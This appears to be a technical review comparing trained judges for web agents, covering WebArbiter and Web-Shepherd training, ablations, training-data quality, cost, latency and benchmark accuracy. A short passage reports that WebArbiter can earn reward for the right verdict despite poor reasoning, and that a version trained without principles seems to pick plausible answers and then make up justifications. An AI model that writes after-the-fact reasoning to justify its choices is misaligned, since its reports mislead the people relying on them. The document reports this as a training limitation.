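A program computes the first three scores by having an agent continue from the step several times and checking how each attempt ends. If two of three continuations succeed, the odds of success are 2/3. GPT-4o assigns the other two scores. The model learns to predict all five, and a small additional network, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, sets the weight of each score for a given task. Miao and colleagues used 78,000 training pairs.

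Labels based on real outcomes avoid the problem of valid alternatives, because an unusual action gets a high score if it leads to success. They also accounted for most of the improvement when the model guided an agent on WebArena. Using only the three simulated qualities raised success from 20.6% to 35.9%, while using only the two labeled by GPT-4o raised it to 22.5% and using all five raised it to 38.2%. However, simulation requires sites that researchers can reset, which rules out most of the 50 real sites that Kim and colleagues used.

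Other reward models get their labels from different sources. Among those that *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* surveys, GUI-Shepherd was trained on scores and explanations from human annotators, and ProgRM was trained on how far an attempt had progressed through the key steps of a successful one.

### Comparing two actions

Zhang and colleagues argue that single scores show too little of a judge's reasoning and that checklists fail when a site allows several routes. In one example, an agent must create a milestone, a dated project goal, on a GitLab site. It can open "Issues", where milestones are managed, or "Project information". Web-Shepherd preferred the less direct route through "Project information" because its checklist included finding the milestone option there.

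WebArbiter receives the instruction, the accessibility tree, the history and two proposed actions with the policy's thoughts. It then writes a summary of the current state, the principles that matter for this choice, an analysis of both actions and the name of the better one, in that order. The principles do not come from a fixed checklist. For the milestone task, they were choosing a real element (25%), moving towards the goal (45%) and avoiding detours (20%), and WebArbiter correctly chose "Issues".

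The three percentages are part of the written reasoning and aren't used to calculate a score. Only the final choice counts. The percentages add up to 90%, and the weights in another published example add up to 110%.

WebArbiter is trained in two stages. In the first, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote principles, analyses and verdicts for 10,000 of the roughly 30,000 pairs, and WebArbiter learned to reproduce them. This is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The loss is the same as Web-Shepherd's, with o3's text as the target.

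In the second stage, WebArbiter learned from its own attempts on the remaining pairs through reinforcement learning. The main version wrote seven answers for each pair. An answer earned +1 if it named the right action and −1 otherwise, and training made answers that beat the average of the seven more likely. If five were right, the average was about 0.43, so each right answer was 0.57 above it and each wrong one was 1.43 below it. If all seven were right or all were wrong, the model learned nothing from that pair. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from what it had learned from o3.

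The reward depends only on the verdict, so WebArbiter can earn +1 for the right choice even when its reasoning is poor. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that its written analysis is sound.

When an agent has five candidate actions, WebArbiter runs a knockout tournament. It compares the actions in pairs and keeps the winner of each pair until one is left, which the agent executes. This takes four comparisons, while Web-Shepherd generates five evaluations for each action, or 25 in total.

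WebArbiter's 7-billion-parameter version picks the right action in 89.2% of pairs on WebPRMBench, a test that Zhang and colleagues built. If errors were independent, the right action would beat all four alternatives 63% of the time (0.892⁴). It actually does so 74.6% of the time, so the errors tend to cluster in the same difficult steps. A tournament is a little easier than having to beat all four, because the right action has to win at most three comparisons in a normal five-way bracket.

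A comparison shows which of two actions is better, but not whether either is good. Tree search needs scores that it can compare between pages, and a tournament at one page doesn't supply them. Web-Shepherd's scores can also be compared over time. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had the policy revise any action that scored lower than the previous step's.

### Which part of the training matters

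Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of WebArbiter without parts of the training process. WebPRMBench has 1,150 steps from four sources: Mind2Web, WebArena, AssistantBench (tasks on the open web) and WorkArena (business software). All the training pairs came from Mind2Web sites, so results on the other three sources show how well the training carries over to unfamiliar sites. The table gives step accuracy, with the average for those three sources in the middle column.

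| Training of the 7-billion model | Mind2Web | Other three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, with principles in the prompt | 88.0% | 49.0% | 58.8% |
| Learning the right answers, without reasoning | 60.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Distillation only (10,000 pairs) | 63.4% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Distillation without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 42.1% | 55.2% |
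| Full training | 89.5% | 69.6% | 74.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on the familiar sites, but it lowered the model's average on the other three sources below the untrained model's. The model seems to have learned what right answers look like in the training data rather than how to judge an action. Distillation helped less on the familiar sites but much more on the other sources.

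The two stages work best together. After distillation, reinforcement learning added another 26 points on Mind2Web and 10 on the other sources. The second stage also used about 20,000 new pairs, but they probably explain little of the gain, because when the model learned only the right answers, going from 10,000 pairs to the full set raised its average from 54.0% to 55.8%.

The principles seem to make the training carry over to other sources. The version without them had the highest score on Mind2Web, but its average on the other sources was slightly below the untrained model's. Zhang and colleagues think that without explicit criteria the model chooses whatever looks plausible and then makes up a justification. AssistantBench supplies only 30 of the test's steps, so differences of a few points in the middle column could be due to chance. The full version, however, is 27 points ahead of the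 one without principles.

A reward model can also reach a similar score without written reasoning. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* starts from the setup in the table's fourth row, where the model learned the right answers without reasoning and averaged 55.8%. The paper keeps the same base model and training method but adds a description of the page that each action would probably lead to. This raises the average to 72.7%, close to WebArbiter's 74.6%, without o3 reasoning or reinforcement learning of the judge.

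A second trained model writes the descriptions. During its training, it describes what an action will do, and another model has to use that description to pick the real resulting page from two options. This rewards descriptions that capture the difference between actions. Adding the descriptions helped even a judge with no training, raising its score from 42.8% to 54.7%. Much of WebArbiter's reasoning may help in a similar way, by making the model consider what will happen next. Misjudging the effects of actions was one of Web-Shepherd's most common errors.

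How much training helps also depends on the base model. Peng and colleagues trained several models on 10,000 WebArbiter pairs, using written reasoning but no reinforcement learning, and tested them on the three unfamiliar sources. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for the main version of WebArbiter, improved from 44.0% to 55.2%, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 64.0% to 64.6%. The gain from training can therefore nearly disappear within a few model generations unless the training data also improves.

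### Better wrong answers

Peng and colleagues improved the training data. They found that only 24% of WebArbiter's training pairs compare two real elements on the page using the same type of action. In many of the others, the rejected action refers to an element that doesn't exist, or types text when the correct action is a click, so a model can get those pairs right without understanding the task.

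They replaced the rejected actions with more plausible ones. They used 854 successful recordings to map each site, including which elements contain others and which actions tend to follow one another. They then used these maps to pick wrong actions that were possible on the page. On Rotten Tomatoes, for example, a wrong action might be opening the 1984 film *Dune* instead of the 2021 one. On Amazon, it might be pressing the search button before entering any words.

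With the new pairs, Qwen3.5-9B reached 68.3%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 55.5% to 67.2%. More realistic pairs weren't enough by themselves, and the gain seems to depend on choosing wrong actions that are tempting in the right way. Peng and colleagues also made a version that picked wrong actions from the page without using the map. Its share of realistic pairs was just as high, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 42.0%, compared with 51.3% for the full method and 43.5% for the original WebArbiter pairs.

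They also removed the policies' thoughts from the examples. In Kim and colleagues' collection, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B wrote the thoughts for the right actions after seeing the pages they led to, whereas the policies wrote theirs before seeing the results. A judge could therefore learn to pick the more confident or better-informed thought instead of the better action. It's unclear how much this affected Web-Shepherd or WebArbiter, but WebArbiter can approve a wrong action because of a good thought. When an agent had to set a GitLab status, WebArbiter approved a click on element 6780 because the thought described the right button, which was actually element 6678.

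### Reliance on larger models

All of these projects relied on large prompted models to produce their training data. GPT-4o wrote Web-Shepherd's checklists, and o3 wrote WebArbiter's reasoning. GPT-4o also collected the attempts for Miao and colleagues' model and labelled some of them. Peng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check their pairs and write explanations, for about $335 in total.

The larger models could be useful teachers even if prompted models are unreliable judges, because they had help that a judge doesn't get when an agent is running. GPT-4o, for example, was given a complete human solution when it wrote the original checklists. In Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter, the right actions also came from people rather than from a model's opinion. The trained judges may therefore become better than their teachers, which is much less likely for a judge trained on another model's verdicts,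 such as OpenWebRL's.

Mistakes by the larger models still end up in the training data. Peng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each of their 10,000 pairs up to five times, and discarded a pair only if the model disagreed with the label every time. This removed 179 pairs, under 2%. When people checked 100 random pairs from the new dataset, they found that 12 of the supposedly wrong actions were valid. That is far fewer than the 30 in WebArbiter's data, but the automatic check had missed most of the 12.

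### Judging from text

WebArbiter uses only the accessibility tree, and the best version of Web-Shepherd also uses only text, so both miss some of what a person would see. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to open a to-do list and could either click the link or hover the pointer over it. WebArbiter ranked hovering higher because it seemed safer and might reveal more information. But hovering did nothing on that page, and the accessibility tree didn't show this.

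Adding screenshots has not reliably helped so far. Kim and colleagues trained a version of the 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd that received both text and screenshots. Its trajectory accuracy was higher than the text version's on the WebArena part of their test (65.0% versus 60.0%) but lower on all three Mind2Web parts. They suggest that combining the two kinds of input can add noise. A screenshot also wouldn't have settled the hovering case, because it shows the page before the action, not how the page will respond.

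## Cost and latency

Kim and colleagues expect a trained judge to save money and time, which would partly justify the work of training it. They put a tree search over WebArena at about $14,000 with GPT-4o, and at 40 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. They also compare the price of judgements from Web-Shepherd and from several prompted models.

### What the $14,000 pays for

One attempt with Koh and colleagues' tree search can require 2,000 answers from the judge (five moves, 20 pages per move and 20 answers per page). The policy generates up to 1,900 outputs, 20 for every page except the last of each search, which only needs a score.

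Action ranking needs far fewer answers. Web-Shepherd generates 250 answers to rank five actions at each of ten steps. The policy generates about 200 outputs over those steps, since Kim and colleagues sampled 20 per step.

The $14,000 comes to $17.24 for each of WebArena's 812 tasks. It is the price of a search that uses GPT-4o for everything, so it includes the policy as well as the judge. Kim and colleagues don't break it down, but Koh and colleagues estimated that proposing actions cost about twice as much as judging pages, because the policy's prompt includes worked examples and a longer description of the page. On that estimate, about $4,700 of the $14,000 pays for judging and $9,300 for proposing actions. A free evaluator would reduce the bill by a third, to about $11.50 a task. (The estimate is for an agent that reads annotated screenshots. The WebArena agent read only text, so its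 ratio may differ.)

A more accurate evaluator could cut the cost by more than a third. The search ends early when a page scores high enough, so an evaluator that reliably detects success would also save some of the policy's computation. A smaller search saves even more. Examining five pages per move instead of 20 lowers the cost to about $3,500 with the same evaluator. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the smaller search kept about 60% of the gain in success rate.

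On WebArena, search helped the GPT-4o agent complete about 34 more tasks. At $14,000, each of those tasks costs about $410, or about $270 if the judge were free. Search does not always help. *WebWorld* (2026) tested an agent on MiniWoB, a set of simplified web tasks, and had GPT-4o predict and judge the results of three possible actions at each step. The agent scored 63.8, compared with 64.3 when it simply took its first choice.

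The largest savings so far have come from replacing tree search with agents that predict what each action would do instead of trying it. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that tree search cost 6.8 times as much in API fees as its agent, partly because tree search sends screenshots to the model, and performed better on only some of the sites. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer, which uses a prompted GPT-4o as its judge, was four to five times more efficient than tree search.

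A judge's price matters less if the agent only needs it for finished attempts. *Surfer-H*, a web agent from the French company H, has a policy, a model that locates elements on the screen, and a validator that checks the agent's answer. If the validator rejects an answer, the agent tries again, up to ten times in the main experiments. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (2025) compares two policies, both with GPT-4o as the validator. The agent completed 92.0% of the tasks for $0.54 each with GPT-4.1 as the policy, and 92.2% for $0.13 each with Holo1-7B, a small model that H trained.

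H cut the agent's total cost by 41 cents a task, to 13 cents, by training the policy and keeping GPT-4o as the prompted judge. GPT-4o's validation therefore cost at most 13 cents a task, even with several attempts. H also trained Holo1 to validate answers, but using it in place of GPT-4o made the agent significantly less accurate and saved at most those 13 cents.

### The price of a judgement

Kim and colleagues report that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. Their comparison leaves out the cost of the policy, so it is more relevant to the choice between judges than one that includes it.

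Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for output than for input. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens per "instance". For an input price of *p* dollars and an output price of *q* dollars per million tokens, 1,000 instances therefore cost

81.287 × *p* + 1.953 × *q*.

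They don't state the prices they used, but we can work backwards from the formula. Their GPT-4o figure of $435.74 matches prices of $5 and $15 to within a cent. Their GPT-4o-mini figure of $43.57 matches $0.50 and $1.50, a tenth of those prices. However, *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a measuring tool from Stanford's Hazy Research lab, lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 and $0.60, and GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10. The table compares the two sets of prices.

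| Judge | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost per 1,000 instances | Multiple of Web-Shepherd's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, published figure | $5.00 and $15.00 | $435.74 | 93 |
| GPT-4o, list price | $2.50 and $10.00 | $222.75 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, published figure | $0.50 and $1.50 | $43.57 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, list price | $0.15 and $0.60 | $13.36 | 2.9 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | GPU at $1.19 an hour | $4.67 | 1 |

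At list prices, GPT-4o-mini costs about three times as much as Web-Shepherd, rather than the reported ten times. Kim and colleagues' GPT-4o figure may reflect the price of an older version, but their GPT-4o-mini figure looks like a mistake. Their comparison also includes a prompted Gemini model at $13.37, almost exactly what GPT-4o-mini should have cost, so even by their figures the cheapest prompted judge cost about three times as much as Web-Shepherd. Their November 2025 revision keeps the original costs, and the abstract of the conference version still gives the tenfold saving.

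The $4.67 per 1,000 instances is the cost of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd. In the abstract, Kim and colleagues pair the tenfold saving with a gain of 10.9 percentage points on WebArena-Lite, but that gain came from the 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller version gained 8.5 points. If cost grows in proportion to model size, which is roughly true on the same hardware, the larger version would cost about $12.45 per 1,000 instances, barely less than GPT-4o-mini at its list price.

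### How many instances a task needs

To turn these prices into the cost of a task, you need to know what an instance is. Kim and colleagues use the word for both the 776 steps in their test and the 3,880 actions, five per step.

The token counts suggest that an instance is five written answers, either one about each of the five actions at a step or five about a single action. Each answer would then take about 16,300 input tokens and 390 output tokens, which seems right for a long accessibility tree as input and a paragraph of feedback with a few verdicts as output. If an instance were all 25 answers for a step, each answer would be only 78 tokens long, which is too short for both the feedback and the verdicts.

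Web-Shepherd's published accuracy depends on 25 answers per step, five for each of five actions. One answer for each action counts as one instance, so a step takes five instances. Web-Shepherd is less accurate with only one instance per step. The table shows the cost of judging 812 tasks of ten steps each, at list prices.

| Judge | One answer per action | Five answers per action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,809 | $9,044 |
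| GPT-4o-mini | $108 | $542 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | $38 | $190 |

These figures exclude the cost of the policy. If each GPT-4o policy output costs the same as in tree search, the 200 outputs per task would add about $980 over the whole set. Action ranking with GPT-4o in both roles would then cost about $2,800 with one answer per action and $10,000 with five. Both totals are below $14,000, but the second isn't far below, even though action ranking needs far fewer answers than tree search, because the program sends a long page to the judge 25 times at every step.

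Replacing GPT-4o with Web-Shepherd as the judge would save thousands of dollars. Replacing GPT-4o-mini would save about $350 with five answers per action, or 23% of the total cost including the policy, and about $70, or 6%, with one answer per action. For an agent with an expensive policy, the price difference between two small judges is a minor part of the total cost, so Web-Shepherd would need to be a better judge to justify switching from GPT-4o-mini.

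### Paying less for repeated text

Most of the cost comes from processing the page as input. At list prices, GPT-4o-mini costs $13.36 per 1,000 instances, of which input accounts for $12.19, or 91%. Much of that input is repeated, since all 25 prompts at a step contain the same page.

Many providers offer input caching, which means they store the processed start of a prompt and charge less to reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. Sail Research, which sells access to language models, gives typical market rates at which cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Web-Shepherd's prompt suits caching because the instruction, history, page and checklist come before the proposed action, so only the end of the prompt changes from one proposed action to the next.

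Suppose the first of the 25 prompts costs the full price and the other 24 cost a tenth. The average input cost falls to (1 + 24 × 0.1) / 25, or 13.6% of the original. GPT-4o-mini would then cost

0.136 × $12.19 + $1.17 = $2.83

per 1,000 instances, less than Web-Shepherd's $4.67. With a smaller discount of half, it would cost $7.51. The calculation treats the whole prompt as shared, which is slightly too generous. Someone running Web-Shepherd on their own GPU can reuse the page in the same way, so its cost could fall too. Caching might therefore leave Web-Shepherd cheaper after all, but the difference in dollars would be smaller.

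Newer models are also cheaper. The cloud company DigitalOcean's current price list, *Inference Pricing*, includes OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. At those prices, 1,000 instances would cost $9.50 without caching, or about $2.50 if the provider discounted cached input tenfold. The model reads only text, but so does the best version of Web-Shepherd. GPU rental hasn't necessarily become cheaper. Spheron, a GPU rental company, quotes $1.64 an hour for an A100 in 2026, which would raise Web-Shepherd's cost from $4.67 to $6.44.

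Small multimodal models can be cheaper still when they reuse a lot of text. The software company Managed Code published a bill for a large data-processing job in which a small "nano" model processed 4.81 trillion tokens for $129,880, or 2.7 cents per million. At that average rate, 1,000 of Kim and colleagues' instances would cost about $2.25. The rate depends on how much of the text is cached, and cached input made up 77% of the tokens on the bill. The low price is also not evidence that a nano model can tell a good click from a bad one.

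An agent could use a cheap judge for most steps and a stronger one for difficult steps, but the stronger judge can account for much of the cost even when it is used rarely. At list prices, using GPT-4o-mini to judge every instance and GPT-4o to also judge 6% of them would cost twice as much as using GPT-4o-mini alone. At Managed Code, a larger model handled just over 1% of tokens but accounted for more than half of the company's model spending.

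### Annotation, training and idle hardware

The $4.67 covers only GPU rental during judging. Training the model took 16 GPU-hours, which would cost only $19 even at the A100's hourly rate.

Annotation must have cost much more. The annotators wrote and recorded about 1,000 tasks, and for each one they wrote a program to check whether an agent had completed it. If a check failed on the annotator's own recording, the annotator had to fix it. Kim and colleagues don't give the pay or the hours, so any total is a guess. If each task took half an hour in total, at $20 an hour, annotation would have cost about $10,000.

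That makes it possible to estimate a break-even point, where the savings from Web-Shepherd's cheaper judgements equal the $10,000. The table uses the $4.67 figure and assumes 50 instances per task (ten steps with 25 answers each).

| Prompted judge replaced | Saving per 1,000 instances | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at list price | $218.08 | 920 |
| GPT-4o-mini at the published figure | $38.90 | 5,100 |
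| GPT-4o-mini at list price | $8.69 | 23,000 |

A lab that uses GPT-4o as its judge would break even after little more than one pass through WebArena. A lab that uses GPT-4o-mini at list price would need 28 passes, and it would never break even if caching brought GPT-4o-mini's cost below $4.67 while Web-Shepherd's stayed the same. The number of tasks needed to break even is proportional to the annotation cost, which is a guess.

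Most people who use Web-Shepherd don't have to pay for the annotation, because Kim and colleagues released the model publicly. The fixed cost is also much lower for a developer who starts from existing recordings. Peng and colleagues spent $335 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which a developer would recover against GPT-4o-mini after about 770 tasks at the same saving per judgement. A company would pay the full $10,000 if it needed new human recordings, for example because its software looks nothing like a public website.

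Anyone who runs their own judge pays for idle hardware, because a rented GPU costs the same whether or not it is in use. A provider like OpenAI charges only for the tokens a customer uses. The $4.67 cost applies only if the GPU is always busy. If it is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the cost becomes $4.67 / *u*. GPT-4o-mini, at $13.36, is therefore cheaper when *u* is below 35%, or below 48% at the 2026 rental price.

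Renting an A100 for a day at $1.19 an hour costs $28.56. The same money buys about 2,140 instances from GPT-4o-mini, enough for 43 ten-step tasks. GPT-4o-mini is therefore cheaper for an agent that handles fewer than 43 such tasks a day. The A100 becomes cheaper than GPT-4o at three tasks a day.

A researcher can keep a GPU almost fully busy by running a large test all at once and then returning the GPU. An assistant that has to respond whenever someone asks can't do this as easily, because its traffic rises and falls. *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, from the American insurer GEICO, measured the effect and found that the cost per token for the same model on the same GPU can vary by up to 36 times depending on how busy the GPU is.

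Developers can reduce GPU idle time by sharing a GPU among several small models, or by renting a trained judge from a provider that charges by the token. But a provider that charged by the token for Web-Shepherd would take on the risk of idle hardware, and would presumably add that to the price.

### Throughput and waiting time

A judge can be cheap to run but slow to respond. Throughput is the number of judgements a machine completes in an hour, and latency is how long an agent waits for one judgement. Kim and colleagues calculated Web-Shepherd's cost from its throughput but don't report its latency.

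The cost puts some limits on the latency. At $1.19 an hour, $4.67 buys 3.9 hours of GPU time, or about 14 seconds for each of the 1,000 instances. But a GPU normally processes many requests at once for efficiency. If it processed 20 instances at a time, each would take 20 × 14 seconds, or nearly five minutes.

An idle A100 would respond sooner, but probably not in much less than 14 seconds. If it could finish an instance in five seconds, Kim and colleagues could have measured a higher throughput by running the instances one after another, assuming they measured the GPU at close to full capacity. At 14 seconds per instance, the 25 answers for a step would take 71 seconds, and judging alone would add almost 12 minutes to a ten-step task. Using several GPUs, or reusing the page text between answers, would shorten this. Even a model with 3 billion parameters can be slow when it has to read a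 long page and write 25 answers.

Faster responses also cost more, because the operator has to run fewer requests together. In a guide to GPU rental costs, DigitalOcean puts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at $0.46 per million tokens on a fully loaded GPU and $2.73 with only eight requests at a time. If Web-Shepherd's cost rose by the same factor, it would go from $4.67 to about $28 per 1,000 instances, twice GPT-4o-mini's list price. Web-Shepherd is a smaller model, so its cost may rise by a different factor, but it is unlikely to respond quickly at $4.67.

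The 40 hours on one A100 are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues mention them in the same sentence as the GPT-4o search. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's weights, so nobody can run it on a rented A100. The figure must refer to another model, perhaps an open-weight model doing the same search. Over 812 tasks, 40 hours is about 177 seconds per task.

*Web Agents with World Models* reports that its tree-search agent took 748.3 seconds per task. At that rate, running all 812 tasks one after another would take 169 hours, so finishing in 40 hours would require running about four at once or using a much smaller search. The 40-hour total for the test set measures throughput, so a second A100 would cut it to 20 hours without making any single task faster. One A100 is fairly inexpensive, since 40 hours at $1.19 per hour costs $48.

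### What makes an agent wait

In the same paper, the agent that predicted the results of its actions took 140.3 seconds per task, 5.3 times faster than tree search. Tree search is slow partly because most of its steps have to run in order. The 20 answers about one page can be generated in parallel, but the search can't continue until they are averaged, and every return to an earlier page requires resetting the site.

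If a search examines all 100 pages in 748 seconds, each page takes about 7.5 seconds in total, including the judge's evaluation. A faster judge would shorten only the evaluation. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that search can be slow and suggest adjusting its depth, branching factor and budget to fit the time available.

With action ranking, the judge can score all five proposed actions at the same time because none has run yet, and no browser has to return to an earlier state. The wait then depends mainly on how much the judge writes, since a model can process a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Removing the written reasoning from GPT-4o-mini's answers would save at most 9% of the list-price bill, but it could remove most of the wait.

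For a rough comparison, suppose a judge needs one second to read the prompt and writes 100 tokens per second. A 390-token answer then takes about five seconds, and a one-word verdict takes about one. The next table gives the wait for judging five proposed actions, assuming enough hardware to run the judgements in parallel without slowing them down.

| Method | Answers per step | Rounds in sequence | Wait per step | Wait over ten steps |
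|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, no written reasoning | 5 | 1 | 1 s | 10 s |
| Separate scores, with reasoning | 5 | 1 | 5 s | 50 s |
| Separate scores, five reasoned answers each | 25 | 1 | 5 s | 50 s |
| Knockout tournament, with reasoning | 4 | 3 | 15 s | 150 s |
| Every pair at once, with reasoning | 10 | 1 | 5 s | 50 s |

The knockout tournament needs the fewest answers but takes the longest. To choose among five actions, WebArbiter makes four comparisons over three rounds, and each round depends on the one before. Comparing all ten pairs at once would cut the wait to a third, but it would take ten comparisons instead of four. WebArbiter also reasons about two actions in each answer, so an answer may well take longer than five seconds.

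Web-Shepherd's method can generate its 25 answers in parallel, so with enough GPUs the agent would in theory wait no longer than it would for one. On a single A100, the answers share its processors, which can lengthen the wait. Sending all 25 prompts at once also makes input caching less effective, because the provider has to finish processing the first prompt before it can reuse the text for the others.

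Some methods replace written reasoning with other text that also takes time to generate. With the judge in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, the agent waits for a second model to write page descriptions. These can be generated in parallel because none depends on another.

A prompted judge can use any of these arrangements. Tang and colleagues' judge scores all the options together in a single answer, which would take one round, with the provider processing the page only once. The wait also depends on how busy the provider is, which the agent's developer can't control. Running a small judge on private hardware gives the developer that control, which may be a better reason to train one than the savings over GPT-4o-mini. But the developer would have to keep spare GPU capacity for busy periods and pay for it while it sits idle.

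## Accuracy at choosing the next action

Two benchmarks that test how well a judge picks the next action give conflicting results for Web-Shepherd. In both, the judge sees a page from a task and five proposed actions, one of which counts as correct. On WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues built, Web-Shepherd beats every prompted judge by a wide margin. On WebPRMBench, which Zhang and colleagues released eight months later, its average score is lower than GPT-4o-mini's.

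### WebRewardBench

WebRewardBench has 776 steps from 220 tasks. For the 707 steps from Mind2Web, the correct action is the one the person in the recording took. WebArena has no such recordings, so Kim and colleagues carried out some of its tasks themselves, which added 69 steps. They sampled the wrong actions from GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models, removed possibly valid ones with the same rules they used for Web-Shepherd's training data, and checked the rest by hand. Each task also has a reference checklist.

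The table shows the results on the WebArena steps when every judge has the reference checklist.

| Judge | Step accuracy | Steps right | Trajectory accuracy | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.1% | 27 of 69 | 15% | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 37 of 69 | 15% | 3 of 20 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | 85.5% | 59 of 69 | 60% | 12 of 20 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 95.7% | 66 of 69 | 85% | 17 of 20 |

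Kim and colleagues don't give the number of WebArena tasks, but every trajectory accuracy they report for this part is a multiple of 5%, which implies 20 tasks. The scores on the three Mind2Web parts are consistent with 40, 39 and 121 tasks, which would bring the total to 220.

The gap between GPT-4o and Web-Shepherd is much larger in trajectory accuracy than in step accuracy, mostly because a trajectory counts as correct only if every step is. The 20 tasks have 69 steps, an average of 3.45 each. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would get every step of a task right 12% of the time (0.536^3.45) and Web-Shepherd 86% of the time (0.957^3.45). The actual figures are 15% and 85%.

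With only 20 tasks, the trajectory figures are also imprecise. Web-Shepherd's true rate on tasks like these could be from about 62% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 3% to 38%. These ranges don't overlap, so Web-Shepherd's lead on this test is unlikely to be luck. In their introduction, Kim and colleagues compare Web-Shepherd's 85% with GPT-4o-mini's 5%, a difference of 17 tasks to one. That comparison is also uneven because only Web-Shepherd had a checklist.

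### Prompted judges that do worse than guessing

When a prompted judge had no checklist, it rated each action separately from 1 to 5, and a program averaged five ratings per action. With this method, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct action at 4 of the 69 WebArena steps (5.8%) and at 12.9% of the Mind2Web steps. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

Even a judge that can't distinguish good actions from bad shouldn't score worse than random guessing, so something else must be lowering the score. Ties are a likely cause. The average of five whole-number ratings has only 21 possible values, and a model that gives 4 to any sensible action will often rate several the same. In their live experiments, Kim and colleagues break ties in favour of the action the policy proposed more often, but they don't say how the test handles ties. If a tie counts as a miss, a judge that rates every action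 4 would score zero.

Another of their experiments partly supports this. They replaced the five-point scale with three labels (helpful, neutral, not helpful), which should produce more ties. GPT-4o's accuracy on the Mind2Web steps fell from 31.1% to 15.8%, but Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's rose from 24.0% to 29.1%, so ties can't be the only thing affecting accuracy.

GPT-4o-mini may also have been biased towards its own wrong actions, since it was one of the three models that supplied them and a model presumably rates the actions it proposes highly. However, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B also supplied wrong actions and still scored above chance.

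### What checklists and screenshots add

Kim and colleagues tested judges with no checklist, with one the judge wrote, and with the reference checklist. The table gives step accuracy. The Mind2Web figures are averages across its three parts, weighted by the number of steps.

| Judge | Mind2Web: none | Own | Reference | WebArena: none | Own | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% | 30.4% | 39.1% |
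| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 36.5% | 50.5% | 37.7% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 24.0% | 27.7% | 34.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | – | 77.4% | 84.0% | – | 94.2% | 95.7% |

Reference checklists helped a great deal in most cases, but an agent working on a new task doesn't have one. GPT-4o gained about five points on Mind2Web and lost three on WebArena when it used checklists it had written itself. Only GPT-4o-mini kept most of the benefit. GPT-4o wrote the checklists for Web-Shepherd's training data after seeing the human solution. If the reference checklists in the test were written the same way, they give the judge hints about the route labeled correct.

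Besides specifying subgoals, a checklist may help by reducing ties. It replaces one rating with several verdicts (typically two to five), which gives more possible scores. Kim and colleagues changed the scale and added the checklist at the same time, so their results don't separate the two effects.

Adding a screenshot to the text mostly lowered accuracy. With the reference checklist, GPT-4o fell from 53.6% to 37.7% on the WebArena steps and from 50.5% to 43.8% on the Mind2Web steps. GPT-4o-mini also got worse. The exception was on WebArena, where GPT-4o-mini with its own checklists improved from 30.4% to 37.7%. All the screenshots had numbered boxes around the page's elements, so the judge had to find the right number among dozens to locate an action in the picture.

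How the judge sees a proposed action may matter more than whether it sees a screenshot. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges for agents that click on screen coordinates instead of numbered elements. The judge chose significantly better actions when each proposed click appeared as a red circle on its own copy of the screenshot than when it received the same screenshot with the coordinates as text. Changing the circle's size or colour made little difference. Kim and colleagues didn't try marking only the proposed action, so their results don't rule out that screenshots would help.

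### WebPRMBench

WebPRMBench has 1,150 steps. Zhang and colleagues took most of the new ones from an existing collection of agents' attempts that people had labeled as successes or failures. They kept the shortest successful attempts, and annotators removed any remaining detours. The wrong actions came from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rules and a manual review then removed any actions that might have worked.

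The prompted judges in this test compare two actions at a time, without a checklist. A judge gets a step right only if it prefers the correct action to all four alternatives. The table gives step accuracy, with the number of steps from each source in brackets.

| Judge | Mind2Web (707) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |
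| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

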